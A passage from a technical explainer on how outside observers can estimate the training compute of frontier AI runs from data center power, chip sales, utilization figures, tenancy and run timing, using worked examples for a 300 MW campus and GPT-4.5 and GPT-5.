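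The estimate must also allow for the lag between a chip's sale and its installation. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Delivery to the final owner comes later, and installation can take further weeks or months. One quarter is a reasonable average for the lag. An error of a few months makes no difference for most of a chip generation's life, but it makes a large difference while one generation is replacing another. Blackwell chips brought in about a third of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter ending January 2025, and nearly 70% of its revenue from data center computing hardware in the next quarter. Google changes over even faster. According to Epoch AI, its production switched from the TPU v5e to the v6e in late 2024 with hardly any overlap, although it makes larger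 chips for training in parallel.

### Chip sales as a check

Sales figures also put a ceiling on the total number of chips across all sites, because together they cannot hold more chips than manufacturers have sold.

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip shipments by dividing the company's reported revenue from computing hardware among chip types, using its comments to investors, and then dividing each part by an average price. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and the equivalent of 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell.

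That is close, but the estimate could have been further off with a different price per chip. Huang put the revenue from those Hopper chips at $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion to them, which at the same price would mean 5 million chips. It uses a higher average price, so it gets fewer chips. Both of Huang's numbers are probably rounded.

Epoch AI reports that most of the 90% intervals in the sales database extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that is an 80% error factor of about 1.4, similar to the error in one site's power. Comparing the two estimates can expose errors in either one, because a wrong assumption about cooling fans would affect the estimate based on power but not the one based on Nvidia's revenue.

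The ceiling can miss a twofold overestimate because known sites account for only about 45% of the computing capacity sold. If an observer mistakenly used speeds with sparsity for every site, the share would rise to 90%, which is still possible. The check is stronger for a company whose sites are mostly known. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about a million of its Trainium2 chips at two sites, New Carlisle and Madison County, at the end of 2025. Amazon then disclosed a total of just over 1.4 million, so an estimate twice as high for the two sites would have exceeded the total.

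The same disclosure revealed a different mistake. A month earlier, Epoch AI had published an estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips for all of Amazon, 1.8 times the real number. It had scaled up from its estimates for the two sites by assuming what share of Amazon's chips they held. The site estimates themselves are compatible with the disclosure.

Epoch AI's figures for the chips that xAI owns come from its analysis of xAI's data centers, and its figures for Amazon come partly from its analysis of Amazon's. Comparing these figures with the same data centers would use the same evidence twice, so Epoch AI leaves them out when it infers chip types.

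### Chips from Google, Amazon and Huawei

Observers have less information about chips that Nvidia doesn't make. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending on TPUs from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and the price per chip from the cost of the parts plus Broadcom's probable profit margin. For the v7, this gives a median price of $12,000. One research firm estimated $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same spending. The speed is less of a problem, and Epoch AI estimates that a v7 is equal to about 2.3 H100s.

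Amazon's disclosure makes Trainium2 easier to estimate than it was, and the chip is about two thirds as fast as an H100. The number of older chips is still unclear. Epoch AI gives a range of 200,000 to a million for 2024, but these chips are so slow that even a million of them would add little to Amazon's total.

Both the number and the speed of Huawei's Ascend chips are in dispute. Published 16-bit speeds for the 910B range from 280 to 400 × 10^12 FLOP/s, depending partly on the variant. Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for the newer 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is about twice the 16-bit speed. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 150,000 of the 910B and 650,000 of the 910C, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department estimated a total of 200,000 Ascend chips, possibly counting only those made entirely in China.

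Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose estimate is the most detailed, and arrives at 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 450,000 to 620,000. This interval looks too narrow, because converting Bernstein's numbers using Epoch AI's own chip speeds gives about 390,000. Epoch AI's revision for Wuhu suggests that estimates for Huawei sites need a larger margin of error than those for American sites.

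### The estimate for the example campus

The example assumes that the 300 MW campus contains GB200 chips. With 1,200 W per chip and overheads of 1.74, each chip accounts for 2,088 W:

300,000,000 W ÷ 2,088 W ≈ 144,000 chips

144,000 × 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 7.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s

Dividing the total peak speed by the H100's 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second gives about 363,000 H100-equivalents, or 1,210 per megawatt. Epoch AI's estimates come to 1,237 per megawatt for Abilene and 1,209 for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. This agreement supports the arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence for the method because Epoch AI's estimates use the same formulas.

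Suppose instead that the chips are H100s, which Nvidia rates at up to 700 W each. With the same overheads, each chip accounts for 1,218 W, though this is a simplification because an H100 server has its own overheads. The campus would then hold about 246,000 chips with a combined peak of 4.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That is 71% more chips than in the GB200 estimate but 32% less peak speed, so a chip count is of little use without the chip type. Mistaking an H100 campus for a GB200 one would make the estimate of peak speed too high by a factor of 1.47.

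The example assumes an 80% error factor of 1.5 for the step from power to peak speed, chosen so that the H100 case falls just inside the range of 242,000 to 545,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also uses 1.5 for its data center estimates in general, but its factor includes the error in the power. Here the 1.5 covers only the conversion, and the 300 MW has its own error factor of 1.4.

A factor of 1.5 is reasonable only if the observer knows the owner and the opening date well enough to exclude older chips. If the campus had the same computing per megawatt as Omaha's first building, it would have about 152,000 H100-equivalents, far below the range.

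## Estimating how much of the peak speed training achieves

The example campus has a peak speed of about 7.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, but no training run keeps its chips at their peak. Large runs usually achieve between a fifth and a half of the peak speed. To choose a figure in that range, an observer has to know what developers measure when they report their own figures.

### Three measures of the same run

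Developers usually refer to the utilization in the training-compute formula as model FLOP utilization (MFU). It counts only the arithmetic that training requires, while hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chips carry out, including repeated ones. Goodput is the share of elapsed time in which the run makes progress, rather than starting up, saving the model's state or recovering from failures.

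Chips do some work twice because they run short of memory. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but these often take up too much memory to keep, so a developer can discard some and have the chips recalculate them.

*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) timed training steps for a model with a trillion parameters on 512 of Nvidia's A100 chips. A step took 94.4 seconds when the chips recalculated all the intermediate results of the forward pass, and 71.5 seconds when they recalculated only those that take little computation and divided the stored results better among themselves. The faster version had an MFU of 56.3% and an HFU of 57.0%. The slower version took 32% more time to do the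 same useful work, so its MFU was about 43%. Its HFU was still about 57%, because a second forward pass adds a third to the operations.

Suppose the slower run also lost a tenth of its time to failures. Its goodput would be 90%, and it would average 38% of the peak from start to finish. Someone could correctly describe this run as using 57%, 43% or 38% of its chips' speed. An outside observer needs the 38%, because the observer can at best find out when the run started and ended:

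training compute = peak FLOP/s × elapsed time × MFU × goodput

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses the same relation in reverse, to work out how much hardware time a given amount of training consumes.

### What slows the chips down

A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split it across many, and the chips have to exchange results several times in every step. Unless the chips can keep calculating during these exchanges, both MFU and HFU fall. The size of the drop depends on the wiring. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) looks at DeepSeek-V3, a model with 685 billion parameters. On H100s, which have fast links only within servers of eight chips, one type of exchange would take nearly half of each step with standard software. In a GB200 rack, fast links join all 72 chips, and the same traffic stays within the rack.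 Even with good wiring, assigning a job to random servers in a 512-chip cluster can make it two to three times slower, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

When memory capacity is limited, chips recalculate some results instead of storing them, which lowers MFU but leaves HFU about the same. Slow memory lowers both, because the chips wait for data.

Many developers also assign successive layers of the model to successive groups of chips, as on an assembly line. The last group has nothing to do until the first piece of work reaches it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its 405-billion-parameter model, gives the ratio of idle time to working time as

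(P − 1) ÷ (V × M)

where P is the number of groups, V is the number of separate slices of the model that each group holds, and M is the number of pieces in which the data arrives. Meta used 16 groups. When it doubled the number of chips from 8,192 to 16,384 without increasing the total data per step, each assembly line had 16 sequences of text to process instead of 32, and MFU fell from 43% to 41%. If V was 8 and each piece was a single sequence (both are guesses), idle time rose from 6% to 12% of working time, which is enough to explain the drop.

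Mixture-of-experts models also have more trouble approaching the chips' peak speed. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters for any one token. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the chips still have to store all the parameters and send tokens to one another. Nvidia found that matrix multiplication, the work AI chips do fastest, takes about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B and less than half for DeepSeek-V3. The router also distributes tokens unevenly, so some chips sit idle until the chips with the most heavily used experts finish.

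### Failures and restarts

Thousands of chips train in lockstep, so one broken chip can stop them all. During 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, an average of one every 2.8 hours. It attributed about 78% of the 419 unplanned interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Goodput still stayed above 90%. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance's ByteRobust system achieved 97% over three months on 9,600 chips, despite more than 38,000 detected failures.

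Failures waste little time when recovery is quick. Meta's losses averaged less than 17 minutes per interruption. But the example campus has 144,000 chips, and at Meta's rate per chip it would be interrupted every 19 minutes. Losing 17 minutes each time would leave almost no time to train. A developer running a single job of this size must therefore recover much faster than Meta did, have fewer failures per chip, or keep most of the chips working while it replaces the broken ones.

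Some evidence suggests that failures grow more slowly than the number of chips. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs with 1,024 chips and 2.7 hours for Llama 3, which used sixteen times as many chips but failed about three times as often. The two figures come from different clusters. A few bad machines can also cause many of the problems. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), three of the 63 servers in a 504-chip cluster accounted for more than half of the times a server had to be left out of the run.

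### What developers have reported

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists early values from 25% for GPT-3 to 62% for a Google system, and recommends 30% for language models when no better estimate is available. PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, reached about 46% on 6,144 TPU v4 chips with 16-bit numbers, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. Llama 3 405B, also trained with 16-bit numbers, ranged from 38% to 43%, and was lowest in the stage that used very long texts.

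Small runs can reach a higher share of the peak because they need less communication. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% of the 16-bit peak on 128 H100s. Large runs can also reach a high share. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance's MegaScale system reached 55.2% on 12,288 chips with a 175-billion-parameter model.

Recent figures for 8-bit training look much lower. The table compares Meta's result for Llama 3 with Nvidia's 2026 benchmarks of two mixture-of-experts models. Meta reported the 41% figure, and the other percentages are the benchmark speeds divided by the datasheet peaks without sparsity.

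| Model | Chips | Number format | Speed per chip (10^12 FLOP/s) | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100 | 16-bit | 400 | 41% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 368 | 37% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 857 | 34% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 1,048 | 42% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB300 | 8-bit | 1,233 | 49% | 25% |
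| Qwen3-235B | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 750 | 30% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 919 | 37% | 18% |

The last two columns describe the same speed. A chip's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, so a given speed is half as large a share of the 8-bit peak. An observer who multiplies Llama 3's 41% by the H100's 8-bit peak will get twice the speed that Meta achieved. The mistake is easy to make because papers use different peaks. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a set of performance tests, always divides by the 16-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does so even for 4-bit training, with the caveat that the result measures throughput and not how fully the 4-bit circuits are used.

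Switching to 8-bit numbers raises training speed by much less than it raises peak speed. On the GB200, it made DeepSeek-V3 train 22% faster. A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure. At 34% of the 16-bit peak, the required arithmetic would take up 34% of the time if it ran at full speed. Halving that part and leaving the rest unchanged shortens the step by 17%, which makes training 21% faster. Utilization measured against the 8-bit peak falls because the chips still spend as long on communication and routing as before.

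Ceramic AI's blog post *The yield rate of large training clusters* turns this into a rule of thumb that training achieves 40% of the 16-bit peak, whichever format the developer used. Nvidia's 8-bit results, at 37% to 49%, fit the rule quite well.

Production runs may be slower than these benchmarks. Nvidia forced the router to distribute tokens evenly, used at most 1,024 chips, and reported the best settings it found.

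Reported figures can also be wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026) describes a 288-chip job at Nvidia whose software reported an MFU of 54%, while counters on the chips indicated 26%. The software's formula for counting operations did not suit the model's design. Across a group of Nvidia's internal clusters, MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35–50% the company considers healthy. That average covers only the fifth of workloads that reported a figure, and a company's internal jobs get less tuning than a frontier training run, so it is better evidence of how low utilization can fall than of what to expect in frontier training.

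### Reinforcement learning

In pre-training, the text already exists, so the chips can process many thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write its answers one token at a time. For each token, the chips read the model's parameters from memory and do comparatively little arithmetic with them, so memory speed limits how fast the model can write. The system then scores the answers and updates the model.

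Writing the answers takes most of the time in each training step. *RollPacker* (2025) measured a 14-billion-parameter model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens and found that writing them took about 70% of each step, while updating the model took 21–23%. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that writing took 84–91% of the time at the same maximum length, and more than 95% when the maximum was 32,000 tokens or longer.

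Many chips are idle for part of that time because some answers are much longer than others. In *History Rhymes*, the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the writing phase. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) estimates that waiting for the slowest worker wasted half of all chip time in one training run.

Developers can avoid much of this waiting by letting the two phases overlap. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team trained Beam, a language model, with reinforcement learning. Half of the attempts at a task finished within about 12 minutes, but about one update in five included an attempt that had taken more than six hours. The team therefore kept updating the model while slow attempts were still running. It also discarded attempts that missed a deadline, which wasted some computation.

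Measured utilization for a whole reinforcement learning system is hard to find, and some published percentages that resemble it measure something else. *RollPacker* reports that chip utilization peaks near 80% and later drops to zero, but this is the share of time in which a chip's processors are active at all, and a processor waiting for memory can count as active. *ThunderSync* (2026) measures MFU, but only for the chips that update the model, leaving out the chips that write the answers and the operations they perform.

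Counting operations gives a rough figure for the whole system. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If the system trains once on every token it writes, the writing adds a third to the operations of the update. If the update takes 22% of the time, as in *RollPacker*, and the chips achieve 35% of their peak speed during the update, the average over the whole step is 0.22 × 35% × 4/3, or about 10% of peak. If the update takes only 5% of the time, the average is 2.3%.

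Both results leave out the scoring of answers and the reading of prompts, and both assume that the same chips carry out each phase in turn. A system that overlaps the phases should achieve more of the peak speed. Even so, the calculation suggests that an observer who applied a pre-training figure of 35% to reinforcement learning could overestimate the computation by a factor of 3, or by far more if the answers are long. The error in the total depends on how much of the run is reinforcement learning.

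Metering the site's electricity would not determine the number of operations, because the energy per operation varies with the workload and the chips' clock speed. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes lowering the clock speed in phases that gain little from a faster clock.

### The estimate for the example campus

The example assumes that pre-training achieves 35% of the 8-bit peak, averaged over the whole run with interruptions included:

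7.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s × 0.35 ≈ 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s

It also assumes an 80% error factor of 1.3, which gives a range of 27% to 46%, or 1.9 to 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

An error factor of 1.3 is reasonable here, although it is smaller than the 1.5 for the chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as the typical utilization for large training runs, and both ends of that range are within a factor of 1.3 of 39%. Utilization cannot exceed 100% and rarely exceeds 60% in practice, while a developer that has paid for 144,000 chips has a strong incentive to keep it from falling far. It also changes slowly, rising by a factor of only 1.1 a year in a separate Epoch AI analysis of 22 models. Reinforcement learning has no comparable set of measurements, so a factor of 3 would be easier to defend there than 1.3.

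The 35% is harder to defend than the error factor. Most of the reports behind the 30–50% range are for 16-bit training measured against a 16-bit peak, and every 8-bit result in Nvidia's benchmarks is at or below 25% of the 8-bit peak. To reach 35%, the developer would need better software than Nvidia's or a model that is easier to run efficiently, such as one that doesn't use a mixture-of-experts design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists predicting the best possible utilization of a given workload as an open research problem, so an inspector could not yet settle the question by calculation.

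If the campus achieved only 21% of peak speed, as Nvidia did for DeepSeek-V3 on the same chips, it would run at about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and the example's estimate would be too high by a factor of 1.7. None of Nvidia's 8-bit results suggests that the estimate is too low.

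## Deciding how much of a site's computing went into one training run

At 35% of peak speed, the example campus can perform about 2.5 × 10^20 useful operations per second. A full year at that rate would come to 7.9 × 10^27 FLOP, but no developer uses a whole campus to train one model for a year. The observer has to estimate who uses the campus, how much of it the run occupied and for how many days, and most of the evidence comes from outside the campus.

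### Who uses the chips

xAI built Colossus 1, the older of the two Memphis sites, in 2024. It is the same size as the example campus. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take over the computing there. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026), the site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 MW, which Anthropic planned to use to process requests from its Claude subscribers. The change of tenant did not require new buildings or cooling equipment. An observer who applied the training-compute formula to the site that summer would have estimated the size of a large training run when there wasn't one.

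The list of tenants soon changed again. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, first wrote that xAI was keeping the larger Colossus 2 for its own work. On June 11 he added that Anthropic had booked capacity there too and that Google had bought capacity from xAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips, so knowing who owns a site helps little in working out whose model is being trained there. It helps only slightly more when the owner has its own AI laboratory. Google reports that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. The rest is split between its laboratory, Google DeepMind, and internal uses such as recommending content. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) guesses that DeepMind gets slightly less than half of Google's total, counting the chips that serve its models to cloud customers. Third-party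 estimates are that Meta used about half of its computing for frontier AI in mid-2025 and half for the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

These splits are uncertain even for a whole company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that DeepMind used 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million. For any one building, the share could be anything from none to all.

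### What the tenant does with them

Knowing the tenant helps, because some developers' accounts show how they divide their computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing about equally between serving users and research and development (R&D) in 2025. Anthropic now devotes a larger share to R&D. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. The filing describes the computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the same chips may train a model one week and serve customers the next.

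Most R&D computing does not go into the runs that produce released models. OpenAI's 2024 spending is the best-documented case. Epoch AI started from press reports, based on documents OpenAI had shared with investors, that listed costs of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years in its accounts, and the $1 billion was one year's share. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. It then added training and research, because outsiders do not know how OpenAI distinguishes them, and got $5 billion of R&D computing. If OpenAI spread the research cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion.

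Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models released or announced from the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. This window is a quarter later than calendar year 2024 because developers release a model some time after training it. For GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI multiplied three ranges, each from the 10th to the 90th percentile: 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values give $130 million and the high values give $1.2 billion. Using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints gives about $390 million.

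For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the training compute in FLOP and converted it to dollars. The ranges are wide, at 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP for Sora Turbo, a video model. For reasoning models such as o1 and o3, which OpenAI presumably built on GPT-4o and its smaller version, Epoch AI counted only the additional training, which it estimated at 1% to 30% of the base model's compute.

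All the final runs cost about $500 million, or a tenth of the spending on R&D computing. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The R&D total is uncertain because the investor documents dated from September 2024 and included a projection for the last quarter, but even with a moderate error in it, the final runs would still be a small share.

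*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) applied the same method to MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
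| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%, but that is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes the experiments for those models.

Denain and Wu point out that these are shares of spending, not FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently, since jobs fail and chips sit idle between runs. If OpenAI's other R&D work achieved half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for 9.6% of the spending but about 17.5% of the FLOP.

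A final run also takes only a few months, so it can occupy far more than a tenth of the chips during that time. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents during 2024, according to Epoch AI, so it probably had around 200,000 in the middle of the year. The 40,000 to 100,000 H100s assigned to GPT-4.5 would be between a fifth and a half of that. One half is therefore a more plausible share than one tenth for a campus that housed a developer's main run.

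### How long a run lasts

Epoch AI found that training time for the largest models has grown by a factor of 1.53 a year since 2018, with an 80% range from 1.37 to 1.71. Across notable models of all sizes, the factor over the past decade was closer to 1.3 a year. Starting from 90 days, training runs would reach nine months in about two and a half years at the faster rate and in a little over four years at the slower one.

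There is an economic argument that this growth has to stop. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed release date T, and buys its chips on the day S when training starts. If the operations per second that a dollar buys grow at a steady rate g, the total operations per dollar are proportional to

(T − S) × e^(gS)

Delaying the start by a month leaves one month less for training, but the run uses better chips. The two effects balance when the run length, T − S, equals 1/g, where g is the rate at which chips improve. Epoch AI's value for g was 0.281 a year, which gives a limit of about 43 months, too long to constrain anyone. But better algorithms and growing budgets also favor waiting, so their growth rates add to g and shorten the limit. With all three included, the limit was 5.4 months.

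Past runs do not support the argument behind this limit. In a set of 95 runs up to about 2023, the longest lasted six months, which is more than the strictest version of the limit allows. The average run used chips that had been on the market for two and a half years and offered about half as much computing per dollar as the best available. Developers who timed their purchases as the argument assumes would not have used such outdated chips.

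Two of the assumptions are especially weak. First, chips improve in jumps every year or two, so waiting a few months often gains nothing. Second, the developer still has useful chips when the run ends, so buying them late is much less wasteful than the formula implies. If a developer could rent any number of chips for any period, then by the same reasoning, it should wait until the last possible day and rent an enormous number.

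A limit of around a year is still plausible because a longer run delays the release while competitors keep releasing models. The observer can use this limit as a rough ceiling, but estimating the length of a particular run requires clues about when it started and ended.

A training run could not have started at a site before the site got power. Treating that date as the actual start usually overestimates the run's length, because the owner still has to install and test the chips, and the tenant may first use them for experiments or to serve users. Campuses that open in stages are harder to estimate, since a run may start in the first building and expand into the next.

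A training run can end no later than the model's release date, and it usually ends months earlier. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4.5's run likely began in May 2024 and ended in September, about five months before OpenAI released the model. Denain and Wu allow one quarter for the gap between spending and release. Changing the assumed gap by two months matters little for an annual budget, but two months is more than half the length of a 100-day run.

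Statements from staff can be the best evidence when they name a model and a date, but many are vague. A remark that a model has "finished training" may refer only to pre-training, with months of post-training still to come. Statements about cost are also imprecise. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI could conclude only that the run used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

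The training cutoff, the date of the latest events in the model's training data, is a weaker clue to when the run took place. Developers need time to collect and filter text, so a model may start training months after its cutoff. If the developer adds recent text toward the end of training, the cutoff falls during the run. A developer that builds a new model on an old base may keep the old cutoff, which then corresponds to a run a year earlier, possibly on another campus.

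Together, the clues narrow the range of possible training dates but don't give exact ones. Suppose a campus gets power on January 1 and its tenant releases a model on December 1. The training run could have lasted at most 11 months. If the chips took two months to install and the release came three months after training ended, the run lasted at most six months, and a three-month run would fit these dates equally well.

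Even if the estimated dates of a run are right, the chips may have spent part of that time on something else. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. A satellite image from those weeks would still have shown finished, powered buildings. Heat from the cooling equipment would not reliably have revealed the pause either, because other work may have kept the chips busy. Overlooking a two-week pause in a 100-day run causes an error of only about 14%. A pause with no announced end is more serious, because the observer might count months in which the developer trained nothing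 large.

### Runs that use several campuses

A developer can train one model on several campuses at once. Each campus trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the campuses then combine what the copies have learned. The links between campuses are much slower than those inside a building, so the developer has to limit how much the campuses exchange or hide the delay behind other work. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4.5 this way, and Google reportedly did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

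If a training run was split across several campuses, an estimate based on only one of them will be too low. If two equal campuses shared the run, the true total is twice what the formula gives for one. Epoch AI's range of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for GPT-4.5 may be too low for this reason, because it is based on a Microsoft cluster in Goodyear, Arizona. If other sites contributed many more chips, the true number could be above the range.

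Developers have a reason to train across several campuses, since even the largest often holds only part of their computing. Amazon's New Carlisle campus held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at the end of 2025, out of a total that Epoch AI puts at about 1.2 million. But a developer that rents in many places may not train across them. Serving users and running experiments are easier to divide among distant sites than one large run, so a developer may reserve its largest campus for the run and do everything else elsewhere.

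### What to count as the run

Even with complete records of a campus, an observer would have to decide where the training run begins, because developers often release several models built on one pre-trained base. If a developer used the campus only to turn an existing base into a reasoning model, the observer would see only the post-training. Epoch AI estimates that post-training for the o-series used at most 30% as much compute as training the base. The finished model's training compute also includes the compute used for the base, wherever and whenever the developer trained it.

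Researchers choose what counts as one training run to suit their purpose. When Denain and Wu add up a company's spending, they count a base model shared by several models once, because the company paid for it once. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has no separate entries for fine-tuned versions. Both rules are sensible, but a reader who added up the full training compute of every released model would count the same pre-training several times.

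Synthetic data creates a similar problem. A developer may train a large model, use it to write training material for a smaller one, and release only the smaller one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) asks whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the compute that trained the larger. Training the larger model could easily use more compute than everything else combined, so the decision to include it may affect the estimate more than any measurement of the chips.

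### GPT-5, a small run in a growing fleet

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's computing was growing rapidly. Epoch AI's estimate is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It assumes a smaller pre-trained base than GPT-4.5's and adds reinforcement learning, at between 10% and 200% of the pre-training compute:

training compute = pre-training compute × (1 + reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training)

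GPT-5's total training compute is between 1.1 and 3 times its pre-training compute, depending on the amount of reinforcement learning, so a total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP implies that pre-training took between 1.7 and 4.5 × 10^25. That is about the scale of GPT-4o, for which Epoch AI's central estimate is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-5's pre-training took exactly that much, its total would be between 4.2 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and reinforcement learning would have to be about 30% of pre-training to give 5 × 10^25. The uncertainty about reinforcement learning alone therefore makes the highest estimate of the total 2.7 times the lowest.

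This is less than GPT-4.5 used, but the size of the gap depends on the estimate for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's list gives GPT-4.5 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make the gap small, but marks that figure as low-precision. The evidence about the cluster suggests a larger run. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 40,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and both the number of chips and the length of the run are at the low end of Epoch AI's ranges.

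Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to new reinforcement learning methods. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The new methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training and match a model that had used $200 million and $2 million.

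According to Epoch AI, OpenAI lacked time for the additional experiments and high-quality training tasks needed to apply the new methods to a base as large as GPT-4.5's, because Anthropic's models were ahead in programming and customers expected a GPT-5. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve. Epoch AI is inferring OpenAI's motives from outside, but the explanation is consistent with the company's spending. Reported projections implied that spending on R&D computing would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop in total than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller.

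An outsider who estimated GPT-5's training compute from OpenAI's total chip count would have guessed far too high. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI ended 2024 with about 386,000 H100-equivalents, which could have done that much computing in under four days at 40% of their 16-bit peak. The real run took longer because it used fewer chips and because reinforcement learning runs at lower utilization. Assuming that half the chips worked on the model for 100 days gives 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 13 times Epoch AI's estimate.

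A fleet is a better guide to the trend over several years. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, close to the long-run rate of 4.2 times a year that Epoch AI finds for the largest models' training compute. But the best models are not always the largest. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI gives for the most compute-intensive models, compute would have grown more than fiftyfold over that period.

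Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon be a large part of the total, and further growth would then require larger runs. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, though it said a shortage of good data or training tasks could prevent this. The fleet limits how much compute a run can use, and the developer's research decisions determine how far below that limit the run falls.

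### Recognizing training from electrical measurements

Measuring power use at the site could distinguish training from serving users better than satellite images can. In synchronous training, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, which takes less power than calculating. This cycle repeats about once a second, making the whole site's power draw rise and fall. Chips that serve users don't share a cycle, because requests start and finish at different times.

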